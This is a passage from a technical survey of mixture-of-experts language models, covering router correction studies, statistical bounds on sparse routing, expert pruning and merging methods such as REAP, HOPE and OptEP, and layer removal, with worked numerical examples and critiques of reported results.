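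On hard tokens, the router's choice seems to be about as good as a typical alternative, even though the 0.8% rate is below the 3% expected by chance (one set in 33). The alternatives are random departures from the router's choice, so the best and worst results are both likely to come from them. On fragile tokens, the router's set was among the top ten 37% of the time, against 30% by chance. Yoon and colleagues also found that the probability with the router's set closely followed the average over the alternatives.

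Hindsight also accounts for part of the 20-point gap. Suppose a solution could continue equally well with "so" or "therefore". The "best" set of experts will be one that assigns a higher probability to whichever word the solution used, even though the router made no mistake. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the recorded token was a lucky choice.

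Their second experiment avoids this issue by testing whether a model solves more problems with a better router. They retrained only the router in the last layer, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. On each token with a high loss, they sampled alternative sets of experts and found the one with the lowest loss. If its loss was lower than that of the router's set, they trained the router to raise the scores of experts that appeared only in the better set and lower the scores of those that appeared only in its own. They trained each model's router on about 2,200 correct solutions. At test time, the models used ordinary top-K routing.

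Yoon and colleagues tested two models on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each, and measured the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts was right. The retrained routers did slightly better for most numbers of attempts, and the confidence intervals did not overlap for part of the range. The researchers describe this as evidence that changing the routing alone can fix some errors, not as a practical method.

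The evidence for how the improvement arises is mixed. When the original model's solutions were rerun with the new router, the set of experts it picked was the best on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the right token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The new router was also compared only with the original one. A router trained in the ordinary way on the same solutions might have improved too, so the experiment can't show how much comparing alternative sets helped.

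### Re-weighting experts for each question

*C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) reports much larger gains from adjusting the experts' weights separately for each test question in two small models, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE. Changing the weights can also change which experts are in the top K.

They first used the correct answers to estimate how much accuracy could improve with better routing. For each question, they changed the routing weights step by step to make the right answer more likely. Average accuracy over six sets of multiple-choice questions rose from 69.9% to 85.2% for OLMoE and from 66.4% to 80.8% for DeepSeekMoE. These gains are the basis for their claim that ordinary routing leaves an accuracy gap of 10–20%.

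That figure is an upper limit, and probably a loose one. An optimiser that is given the answer and can adjust tens to hundreds of weights can push the model towards that answer even if the new experts suit the question no better. The result shows that some set of weights produces the right answer, but not that a router could find that set.

The practical version does without the answer:

1. Start from a reference collection of questions that the model answers correctly.
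2. Find the three questions in it most similar to the new one.
3. Adjust the routing weights in ten steps to reduce the loss on those three questions, giving the most similar ones the most influence.
4. Answer the new question with the adjusted weights.

Li and colleagues get the best results by adjusting only the weights for the last token of the question, and only in the last five layers. They can also limit the adjustment to the 20 highest-scoring of OLMoE's 64 experts, because these almost always include the eight that a full adjustment would select.

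| Average accuracy | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routing | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Similar questions added to the prompt | 73.7% | 69.5% |
| Weights adjusted on similar questions | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Weights adjusted on the correct answer | 85.2% | 80.8% |

Li and colleagues' main claim is a gain of 7–15%. This fits OLMoE, whose gains range from 7.3 to 15.0 percentage points across the six tests, but DeepSeekMoE's range from 5.9 to 10.8. They also say that their method captures about 93% of the upper limit. This figure is the method's accuracy (79.2%) divided by the upper limit's (85.2%), and ordinary routing already reaches 82% by the same calculation. The method closes 61% of the gap between ordinary routing and the upper limit for OLMoE, and 56% for DeepSeekMoE.

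These improvements are still large, but they may be somewhat overstated because Li and colleagues compared different numbers of neighbours, steps and layers on the same tests they used for their final results. With one neighbour instead of three, for example, OLMoE's average is 75.3%.

### What information each correction used

An ordinary router has only the token's activation at its own layer. Most of the corrections above used something more.

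| Correction | Extra information | When it was used |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 33 sets | The next token of a correct solution | While choosing the experts |
| Retrained last-layer router | The next tokens of about 2,200 correct solutions | During training only |
| Weights adjusted on the correct answer | The answer to the question itself | While choosing the experts |
| Weights adjusted on similar questions | The answers to three similar questions | While choosing the experts |

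Only the retrained router chose experts using nothing beyond its usual input, so it is the fairest test of whether routers use that input poorly. The improvement was small, but the retraining was limited to one layer and a few thousand solutions. A model that compared alternative sets of experts throughout training might gain more. Yoon and colleagues propose this but have not tried it, and running the extra sets would use up some of the computation that sparse routing saves.

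An operator could use the similar-questions method, given a suitable collection of answered questions and time for the extra steps. The method brings in new information, which would provide some of the benefit however the model received it, so the gains don't show that the router misjudged the original question. Putting similar questions in the prompt raised OLMoE's accuracy by 3.8 points. Adjusting the routing weights raised it by 9.3, so routing seems to be an effective way to use the information.

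### The learning cost of sparse routing

Sparse routing clearly saves computation. Statisticians have recently asked whether it also reduces the amount of data a model needs, and Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, conclude that in the worst case it doesn't. Suppose there are n experts with d parameters each, a router with r parameters, and m training examples. If every expert runs on every input, the error from having limited data is at most of the order of

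(n × d + r) / m,

ignoring logarithmic factors. One might expect top-K routing to replace n with K, since only K experts run at a time. But different inputs use different experts, so the model still has to learn all of them. If 1,000 examples divide evenly among ten experts and each example uses one expert, each expert learns from only 100. For simple linear experts, Ghosh and colleagues prove that no method of learning can avoid this dependence on n.

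Top-K routing also adds a cost of its own, because of the abrupt switches in the worked example. When all experts run, a small error in the router's weights causes a small error in the output. With top-K routing it can swap one expert for another. The added term is of the order of

c × [ln m + 2K ln(en/K)] / m,

where e is about 2.718 and c measures how many different patterns of selection the router can produce. The quantity K ln(en/K) is a simple upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible sets. For 8 experts out of 256, the limit is 35.7 and the exact logarithm is 33.6.

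The bound depends on the number of possible sets only through its logarithm, which grows slowly. Going from 128 experts to 256 multiplies the number of sets by almost 290, to 4.1 × 10¹⁴, but raises the logarithm only from 28.0 to 33.6. For linear routers, which most language models use, Ghosh and colleagues prove a better bound without this factor. Choosing among sets then adds about as much to the bound as learning the router's weights does. A linear router can't assign sets to inputs arbitrarily, so most of the possible sets don't have to be counted separately.

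The router's flexibility must be limited in some way. Ghosh and colleagues construct a router with a single parameter whose scores oscillate faster as the parameter shrinks. With top-1 routing, no amount of data is enough to learn this router reliably, although it is learnable if both of its experts always run. In experiments with four experts and synthetic data, they found that error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. They did not vary the number of experts, so the experiments support only part of the theory.

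### When one expert is enough

The best choice of K depends on which inputs each expert handles well. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares routing with a fixed average of two experts. Suppose each expert has an error of 0.1 on its own half of the inputs and 1.0 on the other half, where error is the square root of the total squared error over that half. Sending each input to the right expert gives a total squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Any fixed average of the two has a squared error of at least ((1.0 − 0.1)/2)², or about 0.20, because giving one expert more weight helps on its half of the inputs but hurts on the other half.

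Top-1 routing therefore suits inputs that divide into regions with one clear specialist each, provided the router can separate those regions. A linear router separates regions with straight lines or flat planes, so it can't send the inside of a circle to one expert and the outside to another.

Top-1 routing does badly when the best output is a mixture of several experts' outputs. If the right output is 5 and two experts produce 3 and 7, choosing either one leaves an error of 2, while averaging them equally gives 5. He et al. prove that this kind of error remains however much data the router learns from. If the router picks at least two experts (K ≥ 2), the model can form the mixture.

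A small K also makes it easier to work out what each expert does from the model's combined output. When similar experts run together, errors in their estimates can cancel out, so the combined output can look right even when the estimate of each expert is wrong. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in recovering the individual experts. If all n experts run together, the bound is proportional to 1/d²ⁿ⁻², where d is the distance between the most similar experts. Under top-K routing, K replaces n in the exponent. With eight experts, halving d multiplies the bound by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, when all of them run, but only by 4 when two run.

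With top-1 routing the penalty disappears, since the output comes from one expert at a time. This guarantee covers only what the selected expert computes on the inputs it receives, not how it would behave on inputs routed to other experts. The results are upper bounds, so the real penalty could be smaller.

Language models probably don't closely fit the idea that each token has a single specialist expert. In all four models that Skliar and colleagues tested, using only the top-ranked expert made predictions worse. This result is not conclusive, because those models were trained with at least two experts per token. A model trained with one might have developed clearer specialists.

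## Removing experts permanently

All of a layer's experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may use any of them. If each token used eight of a layer's 256 experts at random, 100 tokens would use about 96% of them.

Deleting some of a model's experts, known as expert pruning, permanently frees the memory they used. Tseng and colleagues point out that the operator can then serve more people at once or give the model longer documents. A layer can often lose some experts without much harm because routers in practice use experts unevenly. Pruning can also be combined with quantization, which saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely.

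### What happens to a token whose expert is gone

After an expert is removed, the router scores the remaining experts as before. Where it would have picked the removed expert, it now picks the one with the next-highest score. In the four-expert layer from the previous section, the router picks A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Their outputs are 1 and 4, so the layer's output is 1.81. If an engineer removes B, the router picks C, whose output is −4. The weights become 0.75 for A and 0.25 for C, and the layer's output falls to −0.25.

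Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, split this kind of change into two parts. Write g for an expert's weight before the deletion, g′ for its weight afterwards and f for its output. If the router replaces expert j with expert r, then

change = [gⱼfⱼ − g′ᵣfᵣ] + sum of (gₖ − g′ₖ)fₖ over the experts k that stay.

The bracket is the substitution error, and the sum is the re-weighting error. In the example, the substitution error is 0.27 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.08, and the re-weighting error is only −0.02. Lasby and colleagues expect substitution to dominate in general, because re-weighting only scales outputs that were already part of the total.

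The damage depends heavily on the replacement's output. If C's output were 4 instead of −4, deleting B would change the layer's output by only 0.06. But working out the replacement for every expert and every token takes much more computation than a single pass through the calibration data. Most scoring methods therefore use only the deleted expert's contribution, measured as g‖f‖, where ‖f‖ is the norm (size) of the expert's output. For B this is 1.08, regardless of C's output.

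This shortcut may lose less than the example suggests. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, ranked the experts in four models by their total contribution, and again by the exact damage from deleting each one. They then compared the lowest quarter of each ranking, and the lowest half. The overlap was mostly around 95% or higher, and never below about 85%. But they calculated the damage from deleting one expert at a time. When an engineer deletes half the experts, the router's first-choice replacement for a deleted expert will often be missing too.

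Song and Zheng's RAZOR (2026) accounts for the replacement by estimating how much the layer's output changes when the router's next choice replaces the removed expert, according to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026).

### Scoring experts by use and by output

Most comparisons include the same three scores. Xⱼ is the set of calibration tokens for which the router picks expert j, and Nⱼ is the number of those tokens.

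- Frequency: Nⱼ
- Expert activation norm (EAN): the sum of ‖fⱼ‖ over Xⱼ
- Router-weighted expert activation pruning (REAP): the sum of gⱼ‖fⱼ‖ over Xⱼ, divided by Nⱼ

In each case, the engineer deletes the experts with the lowest scores. The three scores can give completely different results, as in this invented example, where a given expert's weight and norm stay the same every time the router picks it.

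| Expert | Weight | Norm | Frequency | EAN | REAP | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 1.0 | 400 | 400 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 0.24 | 36 |
| R | 0.4 | 4.0 | 50 | 200 | 1.60 | 80 |

Ranking by frequency ignores what experts output, so it deletes R, which is rarely active, even though R contributes more in total than either P or Q. EAN deletes Q. It measures outputs before the router scales them, so it overstates the contribution of P, whose outputs the router scales down to a tenth. REAP deletes P because P adds little to any one token.

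REAP divides by Nⱼ, which protects specialists that matter a great deal on a few tokens but ignores how many tokens an expert serves. On this calibration data, P contributes slightly more in total than Q, so deleting Q would remove less.

None of these scores uses the direction of an expert's output, so an expert with a near-perfect substitute scores as high as one with no substitute. Each expert's score is also calculated as if no other expert were being removed.

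Liu and colleagues show that these scores belong to one family:

Sⱼ = (1 / Nⱼᵇ) × sum of gⱼᵅ × ‖fⱼ‖ᵝ over Xⱼ.

Setting b, α and β to 0 gives frequency. EAN has β = 1 and the others at 0, and REAP has all three at 1. To see which parts of the formula depend most on the calibration data, they calibrated each version on web text, code and mathematics, and checked how far its choices of experts agreed across the three. Dividing by Nⱼ made the choices agree much more, and leaving out the router's weights increased agreement further. For a general-purpose model, they therefore recommend the average norm (b = 1, α = 0, β = 1), which they call MAN. For a model with a single task, they suggest keeping frequency and router weights in the score, because these reflect what the task requires.

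They tested this on four models and 16 benchmarks, with web text as calibration data. MAN and a version with squared norms had the two best average ranks and improved on the strongest earlier score by 4.0 points on average. MAN seems to do less well when more experts are removed. Tseng and colleagues found it competitive at low pruning rates, but at 50% its average rank among five methods was 3.2, behind REAP's 2.4.

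### HOPE and the cost of removing pairs

HOPE, short for Higher-Order Pruning of Experts, is Tseng and colleagues' attempt to score the deleted experts as a set. They start from the squared substitution error. It is hard to minimise directly, because the replacements depend on which experts are deleted, so they minimise a simpler quantity instead. For each token,

Z = (sum of gⱼ‖fⱼ‖ over the deleted experts that the router would have picked)².

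If the token loses two experts with contributions a and b, then

Z = (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

Individual scores omit the term 2ab, which increases the squared error when the same token loses several experts. A token that loses two contributions of 1 has a squared error of 4, while two tokens that each lose one such contribution have a combined squared error of 2.

Averaging over the calibration tokens gives a table of costs. Fᵢⱼ is the average of gᵢ‖fᵢ‖ × gⱼ‖fⱼ‖, counted as zero wherever the router doesn't pick both experts, and Fᵢᵢ is the cost of deleting expert i alone. Let dᵢ be 1 if expert i is deleted and 0 if it stays. The task is then to

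minimise the sum of dᵢdⱼFᵢⱼ over all i and j, with a fixed number of the dᵢ equal to 1.

This is a quadratic programme, meaning the quantity to minimise contains products of two variables. Each pair appears twice in the sum, as Fᵢⱼ and as Fⱼᵢ.

Suppose an engineer has to delete two of three experts. The individual penalties for deleting experts 1, 2 and 3 are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the pair terms are F₁₂ = 0.9, F₁₃ = 0 and F₂₃ = 0.1.

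| Experts deleted | Individual costs | Twice the pair term | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Selecting experts by their individual scores leads to removing experts 1 and 2, the pair whose removal does the most damage. The router often sends the same token to both, so that token loses a lot when both are removed. The router never sends a token to both 1 and 3, so removing that pair spreads the losses across different tokens.

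Z leaves out the replacements, but it still limits the error they can cause. A replacement had a lower router score than the expert it replaces, so the replacements on a token never receive more total weight than the deleted experts had. Let ρ be the largest output norm in the layer divided by the smallest. Tseng and colleagues prove that the squared substitution error is at most (1 + ρ)² × Z. The factor doesn't depend on which experts are deleted, so the set with the lowest Z also has the lowest bound. But the bound is loose. If the largest norm is five times the smallest, the bound is 36 times Z, so a set with a higher Z could still cause less error.

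HOPE also multiplies the sizes of the two outputs and ignores their directions. Suppose two experts each have a weight of 0.5. If both output +3, deleting them removes 3 from the total. If one outputs +3 and the other −3, they cancel and deleting them removes nothing. HOPE gives both pairs the same term. The exact square would contain the dot product of the two outputs, which is positive for the first pair, negative for the second, and zero for perpendicular outputs. HOPE therefore can't distinguish experts whose outputs overlap from experts whose outputs complement each other. A high pair term means only that the router often picks the two experts together and that both produce large outputs, though Tseng and colleagues describe it as a sign of cooperation.

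In practice, the method also divides each Fᵢⱼ by the number of tokens that use both experts, not by the total number of tokens, so that a rare but strong pair still counts. This follows REAP, but the result no longer exactly minimises the average of Z. The new averaging also gives the pair terms great influence. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, the average pair term is about a third of the average individual cost. Deleting 64 experts involves 64 individual costs and 2,016 pairs, each counted twice, so with average values the pair terms would total about 20 times the individual costs.

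Solving the programme takes one or two seconds per layer. The solver uses a continuous relaxation, but almost all the values end up near 0 or 1, so rounding raises the objective value by only 0.04% on average. With the pair terms set to zero, HOPE deletes the same experts as REAP, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of whether the pair terms matter.

### Where HOPE helps

Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with frequency, EAN, MAN and REAP on GLM-4.5-Air and two Qwen3.5 models. They calibrated each method on coding questions and, separately, on records of models fixing software bugs. They deleted 10% to 50% of the experts, then tested the models on a suite of eight general tests and on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model solves problems in real software projects over many steps. They tested six pruning rates on the suite and three on SWE-Bench Pro, which made 54 conditions across the three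 models and two calibration sets.

HOPE had the best average rank over all of them, at 2.07 out of five methods, and came first in 39%. In the 12 conditions with half the experts deleted, its average rank was 1.58, against 2.42 for REAP. These are the SWE-Bench Pro scores at that rate:

| Model and calibration data | Full model | Frequency | EAN | MAN | REAP | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
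| Qwen3.5-35B, coding questions | 41.8 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, bug fixes | 41.8 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, coding questions | 50.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, bug fixes | 50.2 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 50.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, coding questions | 28.7 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, bug fixes | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 28.7 | 28.9 |

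HOPE beats REAP in every row, by 2.8 points on average and by 6.1 at most. This is good evidence that the pair terms help on long coding tasks. The 6.1-point gain overstates HOPE's lead over methods that score experts individually, since EAN is only 1.8 points behind HOPE in that row. On Qwen3.5-122B, the largest model, EAN beats HOPE with both calibration sets, but it would be a risky default because it falls well behind on GLM-4.5-Air.

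At 50%, HOPE has almost no advantage over REAP on the general tests. It wins three of the six comparisons and loses three, with an average difference of 0.2 points. These tests may also be a poor measure of what the models can do. The full Qwen3.5-122B scored 27% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. On PopQA, which asks for facts, its score rose from 0.35% to 8.9% after HOPE, calibrated on coding questions, deleted half its experts. Deleting experts is unlikely to have taught the model facts, so the scores probably depend partly on things like the format of its answers.

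### OptEP and direct reconstruction

OptEP, the continuous relaxation that Markovic-Voronov and colleagues developed, compares the layer's output with and without the deleted experts, so it takes direction into account. Each expert e has a number zₑ between 0 and 1. During the search, the layer's output is

ỹ = (sum of zₑaₑfₑ over all experts) / (sum of zₑaₑ over all experts),

where aₑ is the router's score for expert e, which is never negative. The search adjusts the zₑ to bring ỹ close to y, the output of the original layer. Every zₑ starts at 0.5. After 50 steps, the engineer keeps the experts with the highest values.

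With squared error, the pressure to raise zₑ on a given token is proportional to

aₑ × (y − ỹ) · (fₑ − ỹ).

Suppose y is 6 and ỹ is currently 2. For an expert with an output of 5, the product of the two brackets is 4 × 3 = 12, so its z rises. Once the mixture has moved to 5, the product is 1 × 0 = 0 for that expert and for any other with the same output, so neither gains. For an expert with an output of 8, the product is still 1 × 3 = 3. The search therefore stops rewarding duplicates and favours experts that move the mixture closer to y.

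The formula for ỹ mixes all the experts, but the finished model will run only its top few on each token. The search therefore optimises an approximation of the finished model's layer.

Frequently used experts can dominate the total error. To counter this, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' main version weights each token by the sum of 1/Nₑ over the experts it uses, so tokens that use rare experts count for more. It was more accurate than the unweighted version in 16 of 22 settings.

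After the experts are chosen, a second step adjusts the weights inside the ones that remain. It goes through the model layer by layer, bringing each layer's output closer to the original while penalising large changes to the weights. Because this step doesn't select experts, it could follow any method of choosing them.

### Separating selection from weight updates

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested OptEP on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). They used easier tests for Mixtral, an older and weaker model. The table shows OptEP's accuracy with the fewest experts they kept in each case, alongside the accuracy of the best existing pruning method.

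| Model and test | Experts kept | Best existing method | OptEP, selection only | OptEP with weight updates | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 32 of 128 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, coding | 48 of 128 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 32 of 128 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 48 of 128 | 41.7 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
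| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 32 of 128 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 97.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, coding | 64 of 128 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Mixtral, mathematics | 4 of 8 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 47.6 |
| Mixtral, coding | 4 of 8 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 39.5 | 59.3 |

The largest gain on the Qwen models is 15.05 points, for Qwen3-30B on coding. Selection accounts for 10.45 of those points and the weight updates for the other 4.60. Mixtral's 16.20-point gain on mathematics comes almost entirely from the weight updates, with selection adding less than a point. The existing methods received no such updates, so the fair comparison is the selection-only column, where OptEP still does better in every row but by smaller margins.

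In the most striking result, Qwen3-235B kept 97% of its accuracy on MATH-500 after losing three quarters of its experts, but that figure also includes the effect of the updates. Selection alone retains 94%, and REAP retains 86%.

The choice of method matters much less when more experts are kept. When Qwen3-30B keeps 64 experts per layer, it scores 94.7% on mathematics with REAP and 95.5% with OptEP's selection.

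The calibration data also matched the tests closely. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues made a separate reduced model for each subject, using the full model's correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems. For Qwen3-30B, they used 77 solutions for mathematics and 48 for programming. They didn't test the mathematics models on programming or the reverse, so the retention figures don't measure abilities missing from the calibration data.

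OptEP and HOPE both outperform REAP in most of the harder settings, which supports choosing experts as a set. The two have not been compared directly, and their results come from different tests and mostly different models. HOPE's calibration takes only 6–7% longer than REAP's, while OptEP has to run an optimisation in every layer.

### Exhaustive search on eight experts

On Mixtral, it is possible to check how much OptEP's approximations matter. NAEE, a method from 2024, tries every subset of a layer's experts and keeps the one that best reconstructs the layer's output. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues ran NAEE, and also searched exhaustively for the subsets that minimise OptEP's own measures of error. The accuracies before any weight updates were:

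| Test and experts kept | OptEP, unweighted | Exhaustive, unweighted | OptEP, weighted | Exhaustive, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 of 8 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics, 6 of 8 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Coding, 4 of 8 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 27.8 |
| Coding, 6 of 8 | 47.5 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

OptEP's subsets can't have a lower reconstruction error than those found by exhaustive search, yet they gave higher accuracy in six of the eight comparisons. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but the pattern suggests reconstruction error only roughly predicts accuracy, so a better search for the lowest error would probably not improve accuracy much on this model.

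Selection also has limits in Mixtral, where the full model solves 48% of the mathematics problems and the best four-expert subsets in the table solve about 15%. A layer with only eight experts may have too few spare ones for any choice of four to work well. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues suggest a similar reason for OptEP's small gains on Mixtral.

### Merging experts instead of deleting them

Pruning discards everything a deleted expert learned. Merging combines several experts into one, usually by averaging their weights. M-SMoE, one of the best-known merging methods, groups experts that the router scores similarly around the most frequently used ones. It then aligns their neurons and averages each group, giving more weight to experts that are used more often. *PRIME* (2026) argues for merging because pruning must keep or discard each expert whole, so it can't save anything from a useful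 expert that the router rarely picks.

In early studies cited by both Lasby and colleagues and *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026), merging experts beat pruning them on perplexity and multiple-choice questions. But those tests only measure the probabilities a model assigns to text it is given. When Lasby and colleagues had models write code, solve mathematics problems and write creatively, pruning did better. After REAP removed half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, their accuracy on writing code fell by at most two percentage points.

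They say this happens because merging takes away some of the router's control. Suppose the router gives two experts a combined weight of 0.4 on every token, split 0.3 to 0.1 on one token and 0.1 to 0.3 on the next. If their outputs are 2 and 6, they contribute 1.2 to the first token and 2.0 to the second. If the two are merged equally, the merged expert outputs 4 and contributes 1.6 to both tokens. The router can still change the merged expert's weight, but it can no longer shift weight between the two originals.

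Let r be the first expert's share of the combined weight. Lasby and colleagues show that the smallest possible average squared error is roughly

average of (combined weight)² × variance of r × average of ‖difference between the two outputs‖².

In the example, this is 0.16 × 0.0625 × 16 = 0.16. The error is zero only if the experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion. Merging should therefore do worst in models with many specialised experts and highly variable routing. Lasby and colleagues found signs of this in the late layers of such models, where the merged experts' outputs bunched together.

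The formula shows that merging adds error, but not that pruning adds less. If an engineer deletes the second expert in the example and the first takes over its weight, the average squared error is 0.80, five times the error from merging. Pruning does better only if the router finds a good replacement elsewhere. *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression* (2026) derives an error for pruning that remains even if the router adjusts perfectly, when one surviving expert has to replace the deleted one. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither approach is better in all cases. However, their formula assumes that averaging two experts' weights also averages their outputs, which is generally untrue and probably makes merging look better than it is.

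Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' results fit the idea that the number of experts matters. When they reduced Qwen3-30B from 128 experts per layer to 64, the model solved only 1% of the mathematics problems with M-SMoE, a merging method, compared with 95% with REAP. When they reduced Mixtral from eight experts to six, M-SMoE scored 30.5%, better than every method that only deleted experts. However, they tested no other merging method, so the collapse on Qwen3-30B may be due more to M-SMoE than to merging in general.

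Retraining can repair some of the damage. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) shows that retraining the router alone changes how much weight a merged expert receives, but can't restore a mixture that varied from token to token. Restoring that mixture also requires changing the experts' own weights.

Other methods offer alternatives to deleting or merging experts. *DPMA* (2026) learns whether to delete, merge or absorb each expert it removes. Absorption removes the expert's parameters but keeps its place in the router. When the router picks that place, the layer passes a learned share of the routing weight to one or more surviving experts. This lets the engineer control which experts replace a missing one, instead of defaulting to whichever expert scored next. Another family of methods, which *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* describes, keeps every expert and leaves the router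 unchanged. It stores one shared set of weights plus a small correction for each expert, so it works well only if the experts are similar enough for small corrections to capture their differences.

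## Dropping or skipping layers

Deleting experts saves memory but little time, since each token still passes through every layer and uses as many experts as before. Deleting whole layers saves both. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that models ran about 1.3 times as fast with a quarter of their layers removed, and 1.55 times as fast with three eighths removed.

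### Why a model still runs without a layer

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream. If h₍ₗ₋₁₎ is the stream entering layer l, then the stream leaving it is

hₗ = h₍ₗ₋₁₎ + fₗ(h₍ₗ₋₁₎),

where fₗ is everything that the layer's heads and feed-forward block add. Deleting the layer is an ablation made permanent. It removes fₗ and passes h₍ₗ₋₁₎ straight to the next layer, which receives a list of the same length and usually with similar contents.

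A common way to choose layers is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ShortGPT*. It measures how far a layer turns the stream:

BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x is the stream entering the layer, y is the stream leaving it, and the average runs over the calibration tokens. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between x and y, which is 1 when they point the same way. Engineers delete the layers with the lowest scores. A simpler method deletes layers from the end of the model and needs no calibration data.

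Choosing layers to remove by measured loss is slower. The engineer runs the model on calibration data with each layer removed in turn, then deletes the layer whose removal increases the loss least. The engineer repeats this on the remaining layers, so the method is a greedy search that starts from the full model.

### How a small turn can decide the answer

Block Influence can pick the wrong layer to drop even in a very small model. Suppose the stream has three numbers and starts at (10, 0, −0.5). Layer P adds 1 to the third number, layer Q adds 5 to the second, and layer R multiplies the third by 20. The correct answer is "yes", which the model outputs if the third number ends above 5.

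| Layer | Stream entering | Stream leaving | Block Influence | Answer without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 0, −0.5) | (10, 0, 0.5) | 0.005 | No (wrong) |
| Q | (10, 0, 0.5) | (10, 5, 0.5) | 0.105 | Yes (correct) |
| R | (10, 5, 0.5) | (10, 5, 10) | 0.226 | No (wrong) |

P has by far the lowest score because its update is small next to the 10 in the first position, but the model's answer depends on that update, which R later makes large. Q turns the stream much further, but in a direction that has no effect on the answer.

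Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that removing a layer can ruin a model's accuracy however low the layer's relevance score based on cosine similarity is. They construct transformers with perfect accuracy that get every question wrong without their lowest-scoring layer. In OLMo, a real model, layer 16 has a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

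They also removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B using several criteria. The full model averages 70.0% on their eight multiple-choice tests.

| Calibration data | Cosine | Loss on text | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test's own training questions | 59.5% | 54.9% | 67.5% |
| A mixture from all eight tests | 60.1% | 47.1% | 65.0% |
| General web text | About 60% | Not reported | 50.2% |

Measuring accuracy works best when the calibration questions resemble the test, but does worse than the cosine score when they don't. Measuring the loss on text did worse than the cosine score in both comparisons, so a direct measurement helps only if it measures the right quantity. The cosine score also took only about nine minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours for measuring accuracy.

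### Neighbouring layers

All these scores rate one layer at a time, or one layer given those already removed. In *Six Layers Less*, Aagaard and Detlefsen (2026) tested whether such a ranking could guide the removal of several layers from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They removed each of the 32 layers in its encoder, which processes the sound, on its own and measured the change in the share of words Whisper got wrong in four languages. Removing the six least important layers together raised the error rate from 18.2% to 21.9%. They chose the layers using the same test recordings, so the increase may be slightly larger on other recordings.

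Removing a seventh layer sharply reduced performance. Of the ten candidates the researchers tried, even the least harmful did 2.6 times as much damage as removing the original six. Removing six layers chosen at random from the first half of the encoder was also much worse than removing the original six, adding between 5 and 471 percentage points to the error rate in 50 attempts.

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found that the spacing of skipped layers can matter more than their number. They studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. They skipped the layers whose input and output had the highest cosine similarity, with and without allowing adjacent layers to be skipped. The table shows how much of its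 performance the model retained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Layers skipped, of 32 | GSM8K, no neighbours | GSM8K, neighbours allowed | HumanEval, no neighbours | HumanEval, neighbours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 95% | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | 94% | 40% | 60% | 8% |

If GSM8K had been the only test, there would have been no evidence for spacing out the six skipped layers. LLaDA's ability to tolerate eight skipped layers may also be specific to that model. Qwen2.5-7B, which generates text from left to right, retained 82% of its GSM8K score after losing two layers and 6% after losing six.

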